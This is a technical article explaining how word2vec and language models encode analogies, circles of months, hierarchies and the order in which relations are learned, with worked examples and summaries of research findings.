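Word2vec's training task already involves a logarithm. The best dot product for each pair of word and context vectors is their PMI, which is a log ratio of probabilities, minus a constant. Training therefore moves the vectors towards the one scale on which the effects of independent attributes add up.

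### King and queen, step by step

The smallest model that allows an analogy has two attributes and four words. Let the strength be 0.6 for royalty and 0.3 for gender. "King" and "queen" agree on royalty and differ on gender, so they occur together 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12 times as often as they would by chance. For "king" and "man" the ratio is 0.4 × 1.3 = 0.52, and for "king" and "woman" it is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. "King" occurs near another "king" 1.6 × 1.3 = 2.08 times as often as it would by chance. The four ratios average 1, as they must when the words are equally common.

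In this symmetric case, η is zero and γ = ½ ln [(1 + s)/(1 − s)], which is 0.69 for royalty and 0.31 for gender. Each word's coordinates are plus or minus the square roots of these values, 0.83 and 0.56. The table below leaves out the constant term, which is the same for every pair and so can't affect an offset. The table also gives the coordinates from fitting the raw ratios without taking logarithms.

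| Word | From PMI | From raw ratios |
|---|---|---|
| king | (0.83, 0.56) | (0.77, 0.55, 0.42) |
| queen | (0.83, −0.56) | (0.77, −0.55, −0.42) |
| man | (−0.83, 0.56) | (−0.77, 0.55, −0.42) |
| woman | (−0.83, −0.56) | (−0.77, −0.55, 0.42) |

With the PMI vectors, king − man + woman = (0.83, −0.56), which is exactly "queen".

The raw ratios need a third coordinate. With a for royalty and b for gender, and primes for the second word, the ratio for two words is

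(1 + 0.6 a a′)(1 + 0.3 b b′) = 1 + 0.6 a a′ + 0.3 b b′ + 0.18 (a b)(a′ b′)

The last term contains royalty times gender. It is +1 for "king" and "woman" and −1 for "queen" and "man", and it adds a coordinate of size √0.18 = 0.42. Now king − man + woman = (0.77, −0.55, 1.27). Its distance from "queen" is 1.70 and its distance from "king" is 1.39, so the nearest word is the one the calculation started from. (Many analogy tests would hide this failure, because they rule out the three input words as answers.)

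The offsets are distorted too. Parallelism is the cosine similarity between the offsets that one attribute produces in different contexts, here among royals and among commoners. It is 1 for the PMI vectors and 0.25 for the raw vectors. In this two-attribute example, gender's parallelism in the raw vectors is (1 − s)/(1 + s), where s is the strength of royalty, so gender's offsets become less parallel as royalty gets stronger. If all strengths are close to zero, raw ratios do nearly as well as PMI, because the product terms become negligible.

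### Dimensions, noise and missing words

In this small example, limiting the raw vectors to two dimensions would repair them, because it would remove the third coordinate, which is the weakest. With more attributes, this no longer works reliably. Two attributes with strengths of 0.8 and 0.7 produce a product term of 0.56, which is stronger than a gender attribute of 0.3. Compression keeps the strongest modes, so it would keep the product and drop gender. Eight attributes have 28 products of two, and even more products of three or more. In simulations with eight attributes of widely varying strengths, Korchinski and colleagues found that PMI vectors solved every analogy once they had eight dimensions. Vectors from raw ratios usually didn't reach perfect accuracy with any number of dimensions, and their accuracy rose at first but fell as more dimensions were added.

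The same comparison on Wikipedia gave similar results. The 10,000-word co-occurrence table was compressed to different numbers of dimensions, and the resulting vectors were tested on 19,544 analogy questions, on subjects from plurals to nationalities. Accuracy rose with more dimensions, at different rates for different relations. It was always higher with logarithms than with raw ratios, and with logarithms it levelled off instead of collapsing. Before taking logarithms, the researchers added 0.01 to every ratio, so that a pair which never occurs together gets a value of −4.6 instead of minus infinity. The results support the role of the logarithm, which the model predicts. They are weaker evidence for the attributes themselves, since other models of text might favour logarithms too.

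Real ratios also contain much that a short list of attributes would not predict. To imitate this, the researchers multiplied each entry in the model's table by a random factor. Even when this typically raised or lowered entries by a factor of about 2.7, PMI vectors of moderate length solved nearly all the analogies.

The reason resembles the averaging argument of Arora and colleagues. An attribute consistently affects every row and column, so the strength of its mode grows in proportion to the number of words, N. Random errors partly cancel, and the strongest pattern among them grows only with √N. For 10,000 words and a γ of 0.31, the gender mode has a strength of about 3,100, while independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 produce modes no stronger than about 200. Compression therefore keeps gender and discards most of the noise. If the vectors have too many dimensions, though, they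 also include noise modes, and in the simulations the analogies eventually failed.

Another objection is that most combinations of attributes have no word. English has no word for a royal feminine plural past-tense adjective, for example. To test whether this matters, Korchinski and colleagues started with 12 attributes, which give 4,096 words, and deleted 85% of the words at random. This removed almost 98% of the co-occurrence table. They also added some noise. The analogies still worked well at 12 dimensions or more, because the remaining words greatly outnumber the attributes, so royalty is still nearly uncorrelated with gender or number among those words.

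However, the simulation deleted words at random, and real gaps in a vocabulary often follow a pattern. If a language had words for kings and dukes but hardly any for queens and duchesses, royalty and masculinity would be correlated in the remaining words, and the compressed modes would mix the two. The simulation therefore shows that the offsets can survive when most of the possible words are missing at random, but it provides little evidence about patterned gaps.

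### Removing the pairs from the text

Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020), in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, tested whether a model learns the relation between "king" and "queen" from sentences that mention both, such as "The king and queen greeted the crowd". For each relation, they took a web corpus of 3 billion tokens, removed every sentence that contained both words of any known pair, and trained word2vec from scratch on the rest. In a stricter version, they removed every sentence with any two words from the relation's list, so that "queen" no longer appeared in a sentence with "woman" either. These are the percentages of questions that the vectors then answered correctly.

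| Relation | Full text | No sentences with a pair | No sentences with any two of the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family (king, queen) | 91.1 | 85.0 | 69.8 |
| Nationality (Greece, Greek) | 86.4 | 80.2 | 81.3 |
| Capitals of the world | 49.4 | 31.3 | 30.1 |
| Cities and US states | 14.1 | 7.7 | 8.6 |
| Average of six relations | 51.9 | 43.7 | 41.2 |

Family words and nationalities kept most of their accuracy, but capitals lost more than a third of theirs. When the vectors trained without pairs were used to find the Spanish counterpart of Canberra, Madrid ranked fifth, and Barcelona and Valencia took the first two places. So the step still led from a country to its big cities. Singling out the capital evidently depends more on sentences that mention the city and the country together, because each country has several cities that appear in similar contexts.

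Deleting sentences also leaves less text about the words in each pair. Chiang and colleagues controlled for this by adding two new sentences for every deleted one, each containing one word of the pair. Family accuracy was 82.0%, slightly below the figure for deletion alone, so the loss doesn't seem to come from having less text. For strict opposites such as "before" and "after", the strict version with replacement raised accuracy from 27.6% to 35.1%.

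The attribute model accounts for the main result. In a vocabulary of 10,000 words, each word has one partner that differs from it only in gender, so the direct pairs fill 10,000 cells in a table of 100 million. Changing each of those cells by about 1 adds a pattern of strength at most 100 to the table, far below the gender mode's 3,100. Almost all the evidence about the gender of "queen" comes from neighbours other than its partner. The model also suggests why the strict deletion hurt family words more. "Queen" and "woman" share a gender, so sentences containing both are part of the evidence for that gender.

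In 2025, Korchinski and colleagues ran a simpler version of the test. They blanked out the cells for direct pairs in the Wikipedia table instead of deleting sentences and retraining, and accuracy fell only slightly. In simulations with eight attributes, they blanked out the direct pairs for the strongest attribute and then for the weakest, and eight dimensions were still enough to solve every analogy.

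These experiments are hard to reconcile with the second theorem of Ethayarajh and colleagues, in which the offset depends on how often "king" occurs with "queen". If that count were the cause, setting it to zero should destroy the relation. The proof about ratios is consistent with the experiments, because a ratio covers all the contexts of a word and the partner is only one of them.

### Ambiguous words and attributes that interact

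The model gives every word one list of attributes, but many words, such as "bank", have several meanings. The contexts of such a word are a mixture of the contexts of its senses. Because PMI is a logarithm, the word's PMI with a context is generally not the average of its senses' PMI values. Suppose a context is 8 times as common as chance near one sense and half as common as chance near the other, and that the senses are equally frequent. The word as a whole then has a ratio of 4.25 and a PMI of 1.45, while the average of the two senses' PMI values is 0.69. The stronger association dominates, so the word's vector doesn't lie halfway between the positions its two senses would have. Ethayarajh and colleagues give the example of "open is to closed as high is to low", which makes sense to a reader but is unlikely to hold between vectors, since all four words have many meanings.

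Attributes may also depend on each other. English texts about queens may often discuss whom they married, while texts about kings discuss whom they fought, and this difference may be larger than the one between women and men in general. Gender then has a different effect for royals, and the PMI table itself contains a product of the two attributes, which taking logarithms can't remove. Suppose this product adds a third coordinate of 0.2 to the PMI vectors in the example, with the same pattern of signs as in the raw vectors. The parallelism of the gender offsets then drops from 1 to 0.77. King − man + woman is still nearer to "queen" (distance 0.80) than to "king" (1.19), so an analogy can succeed even when the offsets are only roughly parallel.

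In real vectors, the interactions and noise are evidently larger than that. Fournier and Dunbar report that offsets for the same relation are more aligned than chance would predict, but tend to be closer to perpendicular than to parallel. A constant direction is therefore an idealisation of what word2vec learns, and for many relations it is a fairly rough approximation.

Some attributes apply only to certain kinds of word. Tense applies to verbs but not nouns, and "gravel" is neither masculine nor feminine. Korchinski and colleagues extend their model to attributes with a third, neutral value, and find that the contrast between the two non-neutral values remains. The neutral value adds another mode, which separates neutral words from the rest. Attributes that vary continuously, such as dates, form curves instead of a single step. The researchers leave hierarchies, in which one attribute determines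 which others a word can have, to future work.

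## Relations that form an order, a cycle or a hierarchy

Gender has two values, so a single step can represent it. The months of the year form a cycle, and a straight line from January to December would put two neighbouring months at opposite ends. In trained vectors, the months lie on a circle. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace this circle to the modes of the co-occurrence table, which also produce the gender direction.

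### Why the months form a circle

The explanation starts with how strongly two months are associated in text, which depends almost entirely on the time between them. January and February, for example, are about as strongly associated as November and December. This property is called translation symmetry because moving both months along the calendar by the same amount barely changes the strength of their association.

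The paper measures the link between words i and j with a close relative of PMI:

M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i) P(j)] / {½ [P(i, j) + P(i) P(j)]}

For a pair of words that occurs together twice as often as chance predicts, M is 0.67 and PMI is 0.69. For pairs that never occur together, M is −2 and PMI is minus infinity. In the 2025 approximation of word2vec, training learns the strongest modes of the table of M values. A word's coordinate on each mode is its entry in that mode times the square root of the mode's strength.

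An example with the four seasons shows where the circle comes from. Suppose a table gives each season a score of 4 with itself, 2 with each neighbour and 1 with the opposite season. The table is then multiplied by the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0) over winter, spring, summer and autumn. Winter's row gives 4 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 1 × (−1) + 2 × 0 = 3, and the other rows give 0, −3 and 0. The result is three times the pattern, so the pattern is a mode of strength 3. By the same arithmetic, (0, 1, 0, −1) is also a mode of strength 3.

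With these two modes as coordinates, and leaving out a common factor, winter is at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1), so the seasons lie on a circle in calendar order. A weaker mode, (1, −1, 1, −1), with strength 1, raises winter and summer and lowers spring and autumn, which bends the circle into a saddle shape.

The months work the same way. Let C(d) be the table entry for months d apart. Multiplying the table by a cosine with n waves per year gives, for month m,

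Σ_d C(d) cos(2πn(m + d)/12) = [Σ_d C(d) cos(2πnd/12)] cos(2πnm/12)

The sine terms cancel because C is the same for d months earlier and d months later. This leaves the cosine multiplied by a constant, so the cosine is a mode. The matching sine is a mode of the same strength, and each such pair forms a circle.

On Wikipedia, C falls roughly exponentially with the time between months. Let x be a month's place in the year, on a scale from −1 to 1, and let s be the range over which co-occurrence decays. Leaving out a common factor, the month's coordinates are

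a_1 cos(πx), a_1 sin(πx), a_2 cos(2πx), a_2 sin(2πx), …

a_n = √(2s / (1 + s²π²n²))

The whole year is 2 units long, so s = 1 means half a year. Then a_1² is 0.184 and a_2² is 0.049, so the first circle has about 3.7 times the variance of the second. The formula is for a continuous calendar; with twelve points the ratio is about 3.5. If s were very small, all the circles would be nearly the same size and none would stand out. A plot of the months looks like a simple circle because the links between them extend over a large part of the year.

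### Years and places

Years don't wrap around, since 1700 and 2020 are not neighbours. Karkada and colleagues show that the modes are still waves in this case, but they no longer complete a whole number of cycles. If s = 1 and the range of years again runs from −1 to 1, the first three modes complete about 0.65, 1.05 and 1.56 cycles. The first coordinate rises through most of the range, and the second peaks in the middle. Together they trace an open arch, and the higher modes add ripples to it.

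Places have two coordinates, latitude and longitude, instead of one. In 2023, before there was a theory of these shapes, Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* reported an experiment in which the names of places, people and works were entered into Llama-2 models. They fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation, to predict each item's location or date. In the largest model, the probe explained 91% of the variance in location for places around the world and 84% of the variance in the year historical figures died. It explained only 36% of the variance in location for places within New York City, many of them obscure. A small non-linear network did hardly better than the linear probe.

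It may seem odd that a weighted sum can recover a position from a curve. But a straight line is itself a sum of waves:

x = (2/π) [sin(πx) − ½ sin(2πx) + ⅓ sin(3πx) − …]

A probe only has to find the weights. The first sine accounts for 61% of the variance in x, and the first ten account for 94%. With r modes, the remaining squared error shrinks roughly as 1/r for a timeline and 1/√r for a map.

Karkada and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia vectors for the years 1900 to 2020, training each probe on 60 of those years. The error on the training years fell at about the predicted rate. With 60 modes, the probe fitted the training years almost perfectly, but its error on the other years peaked. A good fit therefore means little unless the probe also works on items it was not trained on.

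Gurnee and Tegmark also worried that a model might store only which country each place is in, and that the probe could then learn the countries' locations from its training labels. So they left whole countries out of the probe's training data. In the largest model, the probe's error rose from 0.071 to 0.164, on a measure where random guessing scores 0.5. The probe put the missing countries in roughly the right direction but in the wrong place, which Gurnee and Tegmark called weak evidence that the model itself represents geography. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) returned to their data and fitted several smooth functions of time and place, not only the coordinates, to Llama 2-7b's representations.

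### Theory, word vectors and language models

To compare the theory with trained vectors, Karkada and colleagues estimated the decay range from co-occurrence counts in 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia. Vectors trained on the same text had the predicted shapes, a loop for months and a rippled arch for years. The theory also correctly predicted the frequencies and relative sizes of the modes, but usually not their absolute sizes. The simple version of the theory assumes that no mode has a negative strength, but about half of the modes in the real table do.

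The researchers observed similar shapes in the internal representations of Google's language model Gemma 2 2B, but the proofs cover only word vectors. For 48 US states, which are unevenly spaced, they computed the modes numerically, assuming that co-occurrence depends only on distance. The strongest modes vary slowly across the map, as do those of the word vectors and of two Gemma models. This comparison is looser than the one for months and years, because the researchers chose the decay range by eye and judged the maps by their appearance.

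Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, had already found circles of weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and one of twentieth-century years in GPT-2. They also reported that the weekday circle represents time continuously, because mentioning an early or late hour moves a day's representation towards that of a neighbouring day.

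Later work casts doubt on that reading. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that clock times moved a weekday's representation by at most 6.3° in Llama-3.1-8B, where neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. In tens of thousands of excerpts from web pages, the weekdays formed seven clusters with nothing between them. These results are consistent with the theory, which predicts where the seven words lie but not what the space between them means. On the separate question of whether models calculate with the circle, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary base-10 addition to work out "six months after August".

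### Removing the links between months

Korchinski and colleagues found that analogies still held after they removed the entries for direct word pairs from the co-occurrence table. Karkada and colleagues ran the same kind of test on the months. They set all 144 entries for pairs of months to the value expected by chance, then computed vectors of 1,000 numbers for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the products between their vectors nearly matched the original entries.

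The information must have come from other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. In the researchers' model, each seasonal word i has a peak time t_i, and its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i) [1 + g(t − t_i)]

where g is largest at zero and falls off evenly on both sides. If the peaks are spread evenly over the year, the PMI of two words depends only on the time between their peaks. So translation symmetry follows from the model, and it applies to all seasonal words, not just the months. As with gender, the modes draw on so many words that the edit, which changes only 144 of the table's 625 million entries, barely affects them.

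To check this, the researchers built a small table from the twelve months and ten seasonal words, again without the links between months. This produced a circle with the months in the right order, but a table with the number words "one" to "seventeen" did not. The researchers had chosen the seasonal words by comparing their vectors with those of the months, so the test shows that a few such words are enough to produce the circle, but not that one could find them without knowing the months.

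In the theory's ideal case, the circle would disappear if the vectors had enough dimensions to reproduce the whole table, because they would also reproduce the deleted entries. Vectors with fewer dimensions keep only the strongest modes, which depend on the whole vocabulary.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found a similar effect in autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. They used artificial data with twelve features whose correlations form a cycle. When the middle layer had fewer than six dimensions, the features formed a circle. With six to ten, they formed pairs of opposites, because the network could cancel the resulting errors with a non-linear output. With twelve, each feature had its own direction. The same correlations can therefore produce different shapes,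 depending on the network and its size.

### Chords and stars

Shifting the calendar is only one kind of symmetry. In October 2026, Storan, Tolias and Miolane extended the theory to any group, meaning a set of rearrangements that one can combine and undo, in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*. If the rearrangements leave the co-occurrence table unchanged, the group determines which patterns can serve as coordinates, and the text determines how large each one is. For the months, the patterns are the sines and cosines above.

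Musical chords are a richer example. The basic three-note chords, called triads, include one major and one minor chord on each of the twelve notes, making 24 in total. Transposition moves every chord by the same interval, and inversion turns the scale upside down, which swaps major and minor. Storan and colleagues made a table of how often each pair of chords occurs close together in 371 Bach chorales, then averaged the entries for pairs that these operations can turn into each other. The averaged table has only 19 separate values instead of 300, but it still explains 82% of the variation in the original.

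The theory predicts one circle of major chords and one of minor chords, interleaved in the same plane. In the strongest plane, moving a major chord up a semitone rotates its vector by 150°. A fifth is seven semitones, which gives 1,050°, or 30° short of three full turns. Chords a fifth apart are therefore neighbours, and each circle follows the circle of fifths from music theory. The predicted and actual vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.98.

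That match mainly confirms that the symmetry nearly holds, because the researchers computed the vectors directly from the table. ChordBERT, a small network trained to fill in missing chords, is a more independent case. It has the same two circles, with a similarity of 0.91 to the prediction, although the researchers derived that prediction from the network's own representations.

The positions of stars in the sky have the symmetry of a sphere. If the co-occurrence of two stars depends only on the angle between them, the three strongest modes place the stars on a globe, and later modes add finer patterns called spherical harmonics. Storan and colleagues found this sequence in five of seven language models. Word vectors from four old star guides gave a rougher globe, with an average similarity of 0.55 to the true positions. The researchers chose these guides from 24 astronomy books because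 their co-occurrences matched the sky, so the result shows that the pattern can occur in text but not how common it is.

### Hierarchies

Categories form a tree in which broad ones contain narrower ones, as "animal" contains "bird" and "bird" contains "owl". In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) apply the same reasoning to such trees. They measure distance as the number of steps between two words in WordNet, a database of word meanings, and find that the average value of M falls roughly exponentially with distance.

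A small tree might have "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, then "flower" and "tree" under "plant", and "bird" and "fish" under "animal". If the table's entries depend only on the distance between words in the tree, swapping the plant and animal branches leaves the table unchanged. The strongest mode has the same sign for all seven words. The next is positive for one branch and negative for the other, so it separates plants from animals. Two weaker modes of equal strength separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. With the decay that Nava and Wyart fitted, M = 1.967 e^(−1.235 d) at distance d, the split between plants and animals has a strength of 2.71, and each of the finer splits has a strength of 1.80.

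Reducing the number of dimensions therefore removes the finer categories before the broad ones. Nava and Wyart compared the predicted modes with those found in word2vec-style vectors and in Gemma 2B's output vectors for many trees from WordNet. Both kinds of vectors matched the predictions imperfectly, but much better than after the words were randomly shuffled.

Park and colleagues had earlier found that in language models, the step from a general concept to a more specific one, such as from "animal" to "bird", is nearly at right angles to the general concept's vector. They explained this by arguing that a model should be able to change the kind of animal without changing whether something is an animal. Nava and Wyart found nearly the same angles in vectors built only from their co-occurrence formula, so the angles are not evidence that a model has a special mechanism for hierarchies.

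### Where the symmetry fails

"May" is also a verb, so it occurs in many sentences unrelated to the calendar. In the Wikipedia vectors it lies off the circle, and Karkada and colleagues left it out when computing the plane for the other months. The same distortion appears in all layers of Gemma 2 2B when the input is only the word "May". When "May" follows "The month of the year is", the distortion fades from layer to layer, because the model can use the context to tell the month from the verb.

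Wikipedia has so many articles about the two world wars that they break the symmetry in the representation of years and put kinks in the curve at those dates. Gemma distorts the curve further by processing years digit by digit, which makes its representations of 1735, 1835 and 1935 more similar than their distance in time would suggest.

Without exact symmetry, the modes are no longer simple waves, but a computer can still find them from the actual table. The theory predicts that small irregularities will only bend the curve, as long as they are weak compared with the differences in strength between the modes. Larger irregularities can replace the curve with another shape, and many families of words have no such symmetry. Whether star names have it depends on the text. In a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia, 130 times as much text as the star guides, Storan and colleagues found a correlation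 of only 0.01 between the co-occurrence of stars and their closeness in the sky. The correlation was this low because the names mostly appeared in other senses, so vectors trained on that sample should not form a globe.

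## The order in which relations are learned

The strength of a mode determines whether the corresponding relation is represented when vectors have few dimensions. It also determines when the relation appears during training, because gradient descent learns strong modes much faster than weak ones. If training stops early, the network may represent only the strongest relations.

### Hinton's family trees

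*Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) describes an early, very small network that learned relations nobody had built into it. Hinton trained it on two family trees of twelve people each, one English and one Italian. The trees had the same structure, so every English person had an Italian counterpart. The network received a person and one of twelve relations, such as "father" or "aunt", and had to output the right relative.

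Each person had a separate input unit, and the signal had to pass through a layer with far fewer units than there were people. After training, units in the network encoded nationality, generation and branch of the family, although, as cybertronai's *Family trees / kinship task* points out, none of these is explicit in the input.

These attributes help with the task. Nobody in one tree has relatives in the other, so nationality alone cuts the possible answers from 24 to 12. A father is one generation above his child in both families, so a unit for generation lets training on English fathers improve the answers about Italian ones. Memorising which people go together would not be enough to answer the test questions. According to the notes in Fermat's Library's *learning distributed representations of concepts*, the network had never seen the person in a test question paired with the correct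 answer.

Plain gradient descent on this task, though, does not give the two families the matching vectors that would best transfer knowledge from one to the other. Adding weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step, can produce them.

Hinton's result shows which attributes a network can learn, but not why it would learn some before others. His network was non-linear, so the equations that describe its training are very hard to solve exactly.

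### One mode at a time

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) solves a simpler case, in which a network maps items, such as a canary, to properties, such as "can fly". The network multiplies the input by one table of weights to get a hidden representation, then multiplies that by a second table to predict the properties, with no non-linear step in between. Gradient descent reduces the squared error of the predictions.

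The table of items and properties has modes, just like a co-occurrence table. Let s be the strength of a mode in the data, and a its strength in the network so far. Because the network has two layers, a is the product of two weights, w₁ and w₂. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the other weight and to the remaining error:

τ dw₁/dt = w₂(s − a)

τ dw₂/dt = w₁(s − a)

Here τ is a unit of time that depends on the learning rate and the number of examples. If the two weights start out equal, they stay equal, and the product rule gives

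τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

The factor a keeps growth slow at the start, and the factor s − a slows it again near the end, so a follows an S-curve. Suppose a mode of strength 4 starts at a = 0.001. At first, a grows by 0.008 per τ. When a reaches 2, it grows by 8 per τ, a thousand times as fast.

The solution for a starting value a₀ is

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

and a reaches half its final value at

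t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1)

With a₀ = 0.001, a mode of strength 4 reaches half its full strength at 1.04τ, and a mode of strength 1 does so at 3.45τ. At 1.04τ, the weaker mode is still below 1% of its full strength. The network therefore seems to learn in stages, even though the data and the learning rate stay the same.

In a network with a single layer, each mode instead follows τ db/dt = s − b, where b is the mode's strength in the network. Starting near zero, every mode reaches half its final strength at about 0.69τ, whatever the value of s. So the order in which modes are learned depends on the multiplication of two layers as well as on the data. Word2vec also multiplies two sets of trained numbers, the word vectors and the context vectors.

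### Why broad distinctions come first

An example close to the one Saxe and colleagues use has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four can grow, the animals can move and the plants have roots. Each item also has one property of its own: the canary can fly, the salmon can swim, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. These are the modes of the table of items and properties, again starting from 0.001.

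| Mode | Strength | Time to half strength |
|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 2.65 | 1.49τ |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 2.15τ |
| Canary against salmon | 1.00 | 3.45τ |
| Oak against rose | 1.00 | 3.45τ |

In the hidden representation, an item's coordinate on each mode is its entry in that mode times √a. The animals therefore move away from the plants before the canary separates from the salmon.

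The reason is the number of properties the items share. Each item here has 3 properties, two items of the same kind share 2, and an animal and a plant share 1. The squared strength of the broad distinction is 3 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 3, and that of each fine distinction is 3 − 2 = 1. In a table like this one, the broad distinction is stronger whenever two animals share more properties than an animal and a plant do. Saxe and colleagues derive the same pattern for larger trees, in which properties pass down the branches and occasionally change on the way. An earlier non-linear network trained on a similar set of living things also separated animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items.

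The delay between modes can produce temporary mistakes. For example, three modes contribute to the prediction that a salmon can fly. The mode that all items share adds 0.25, because one item in four can fly, and the animal mode adds another 0.25, because one animal in two can. The mode that separates the canary from the salmon subtracts 0.5, but it is learned later, so the prediction climbs to about 0.38 at 2.6τ before it falls back to zero. Saxe and colleagues compare this with children who believe that worms have bones, though nobody has taught them so.

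The network learns the strongest distinction first, which is usually but not always the broadest. If birds and fish were opposites in most respects, the split between them could be stronger than the split between animals and plants, and the network would learn it earlier. If items shared no properties and each had only its own label, all the distinctions would be equally strong and the network would learn them at the same time.

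Some categories are too weak to learn at all. Suppose that a category has K items and L typical properties, in a world of N items and R properties. Each typical property occurs with probability p inside the category and q outside it. Saxe and colleagues find that a network can detect the category among the random variation only if

[(p − q)² / (q(1 − q))] × KL/√(NR) > 1

With p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, the first factor is 1. In a world of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, a category of 40 items and 40 properties scores 1.26 and passes the threshold, while a category of 30 items and 30 properties scores 0.71 and can't be distinguished from noise. The gender mode stands out from noise in a large vocabulary for the same reason.

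### The course of training in word2vec

Word2vec has no list of properties and does not minimise a squared error. Karkada and colleagues brought it close to the solvable case with a few changes. They replaced the logarithms in the loss with the simplest polynomial that behaves the same way near zero, gave each word a single vector for both of its roles, and weighted all pairs of words equally. Let P be the probability that two words occur together, Q the probability expected by chance, and x the product of their vectors. Apart from the weighting, the loss for the pair is then

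(P + Q)x²/4 − (P − Q)x

Setting the derivative to zero gives x = 2(P − Q)/(P + Q), which is M, the PMI-like quantity whose modes produce the circle of months. Unlike PMI, M can't fall below −2, so pairs that almost never occur together don't dominate the fit.

*The Spectral Underpinning of word2vec* (2020) had already used a similar approximation to show that, when the vectors are short, optimizing word2vec's objective approximately splits a matrix into modes. Karkada and colleagues also showed that, during training, the dot products come to fit the table of M values one mode at a time. Each mode follows the same S-curve as in the network of Saxe and colleagues, differing only in the unit of time.

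Real vectors start in random directions, unrelated to the modes. The calculation shows that they turn towards the strongest modes while they are still tiny, and only then grow noticeably. This step is not yet a full proof, because it drops terms that become small and assumes they stay small.

The approximation agrees well with word2vec. On Wikipedia, the predicted times at which modes appear were close to those in word2vec, even when word2vec used its usual, larger starting values. On a standard analogy test, word2vec answered 68.0% of the questions correctly and the approximation 65.1%. Compressing the M table directly, without gradient descent, gave 66.3%. The same compression gave 50.6% for positive PMI and 8.4% for ordinary PMI.

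The relations are already in the table, so gradient descent isn't needed to create them. It determines the order in which they enter the vectors. In this theory, stopping training early has the same effect as using fewer dimensions, because both leave out the weak modes.

The first modes that word2vec learns correspond to topics. The words closest to the first mode are personal names such as "jones" and "scott", which are common in biographies. Words close to the second include "government" and "council", and words close to the third include "located" and "road". The eleventh mode is about warfare. By the hundredth, the closest words no longer have an obvious theme.

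The analogy offset for a relation such as gender or tense is usually a mixture of a handful of modes, not any single one of these topics. For verb pairs such as "went" and "going", many of the modes that contribute most concern history or change over time. An offset therefore builds up in steps as the model learns its modes, and different relations become usable at different stages.

Karkada and colleagues measured how clearly the word pairs in a relation share an offset. They collected the offsets for about 30 pairs per relation and compared the strongest pattern among them with the average pattern. If the pairs share an offset, one pattern stands out. As the number of modes grew, the shared part at first became clearer, but later modes mostly added differences between the pairs and made it harder to distinguish. Relations whose shared part was clearer at its peak tended to score better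 on analogies. The evidence about when analogies appear is indirect, because the researchers varied the number of dimensions and relied on the theory to translate it into training time.

Analogy scores often stayed high after the peak, even though the offsets were becoming less alike. With more dimensions the words lie further apart, so "Tokyo" can remain the nearest word to Japan + Paris − France while the error grows. A high score late in training therefore doesn't show that the offsets are still nearly parallel.

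### What the theory assumes

The clear order of learning depends on small starting weights. If both modes in the first example started at a = 0.5, the mode of strength 1 would already be at half strength when training began, while the mode of strength 4 would not reach half strength until 0.24τ. The match with word2vec suggests that its usual starting values are small enough, but those of other networks may not be.

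Linearity is a stronger restriction. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) explains that a linear network can represent only linear mappings, however many layers it has, but that extra layers greatly change how it learns. A deep linear network is therefore a reasonable model of the order in which relations are learned, but a poor model of the full range of what a non-linear network can eventually compute.

Saxe and colleagues also assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally common, but some words are far more common than others. The equal weighting in the approximation of word2vec removes this problem. Without equal weighting, training still fits the table of M values but gives some entries more weight than others, and no general formula for the result is known. In real word2vec, the modes mix slightly as they grow.

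*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies the theory to a simplified next-word model. With a plain squared loss, the model's exact solution matches that of Saxe and colleagues, with stronger modes learned sooner. With a suitably weighted squared loss, the model learns all the modes simultaneously. Practical language models use neither loss, so experiments are needed to determine whether they learn in order of strength.

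### Language models during training

*Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025) examined 339 versions of two open language models, Pythia-12B and OLMo-7B, saved during training. It compared the distances between word vectors in each version with people's similarity ratings and with grammatical categories.

In Pythia's input table, the match with one set of similarity ratings came close to its final level within the first 10,000 of about 142,000 training steps. The matches with parts of speech and with classes of verbs that behave alike peaked at around 15% of training, then declined slightly. OLMo gave similar results, except that its match with parts of speech kept rising. These results are consistent with strong patterns being learned first, but this is a loose test because the researchers did not measure the strengths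 of the modes and compare them with the order of learning.

The order also seems to differ between tasks. Word2vec learns topics first, but *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA* (Saphra and Lopez, 2018) found that a recurrent language model learned part of speech before topic. A likely reason is that the two tasks give the modes different strengths. The word2vec experiments used up to 32 neighbours and ignored their order, which favours topics. A language model predicts the next word, which depends heavily on the few words just before it, and these often determine its part of speech.

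Pythia's final vectors also capture similarity better than association. Their distances had a correlation of 0.56 with ratings for similar things, such as a car and a truck, and 0.21 for things that belong together but aren't similar, such as a car and a road. For GloVe, which is trained on co-occurrence, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.50.

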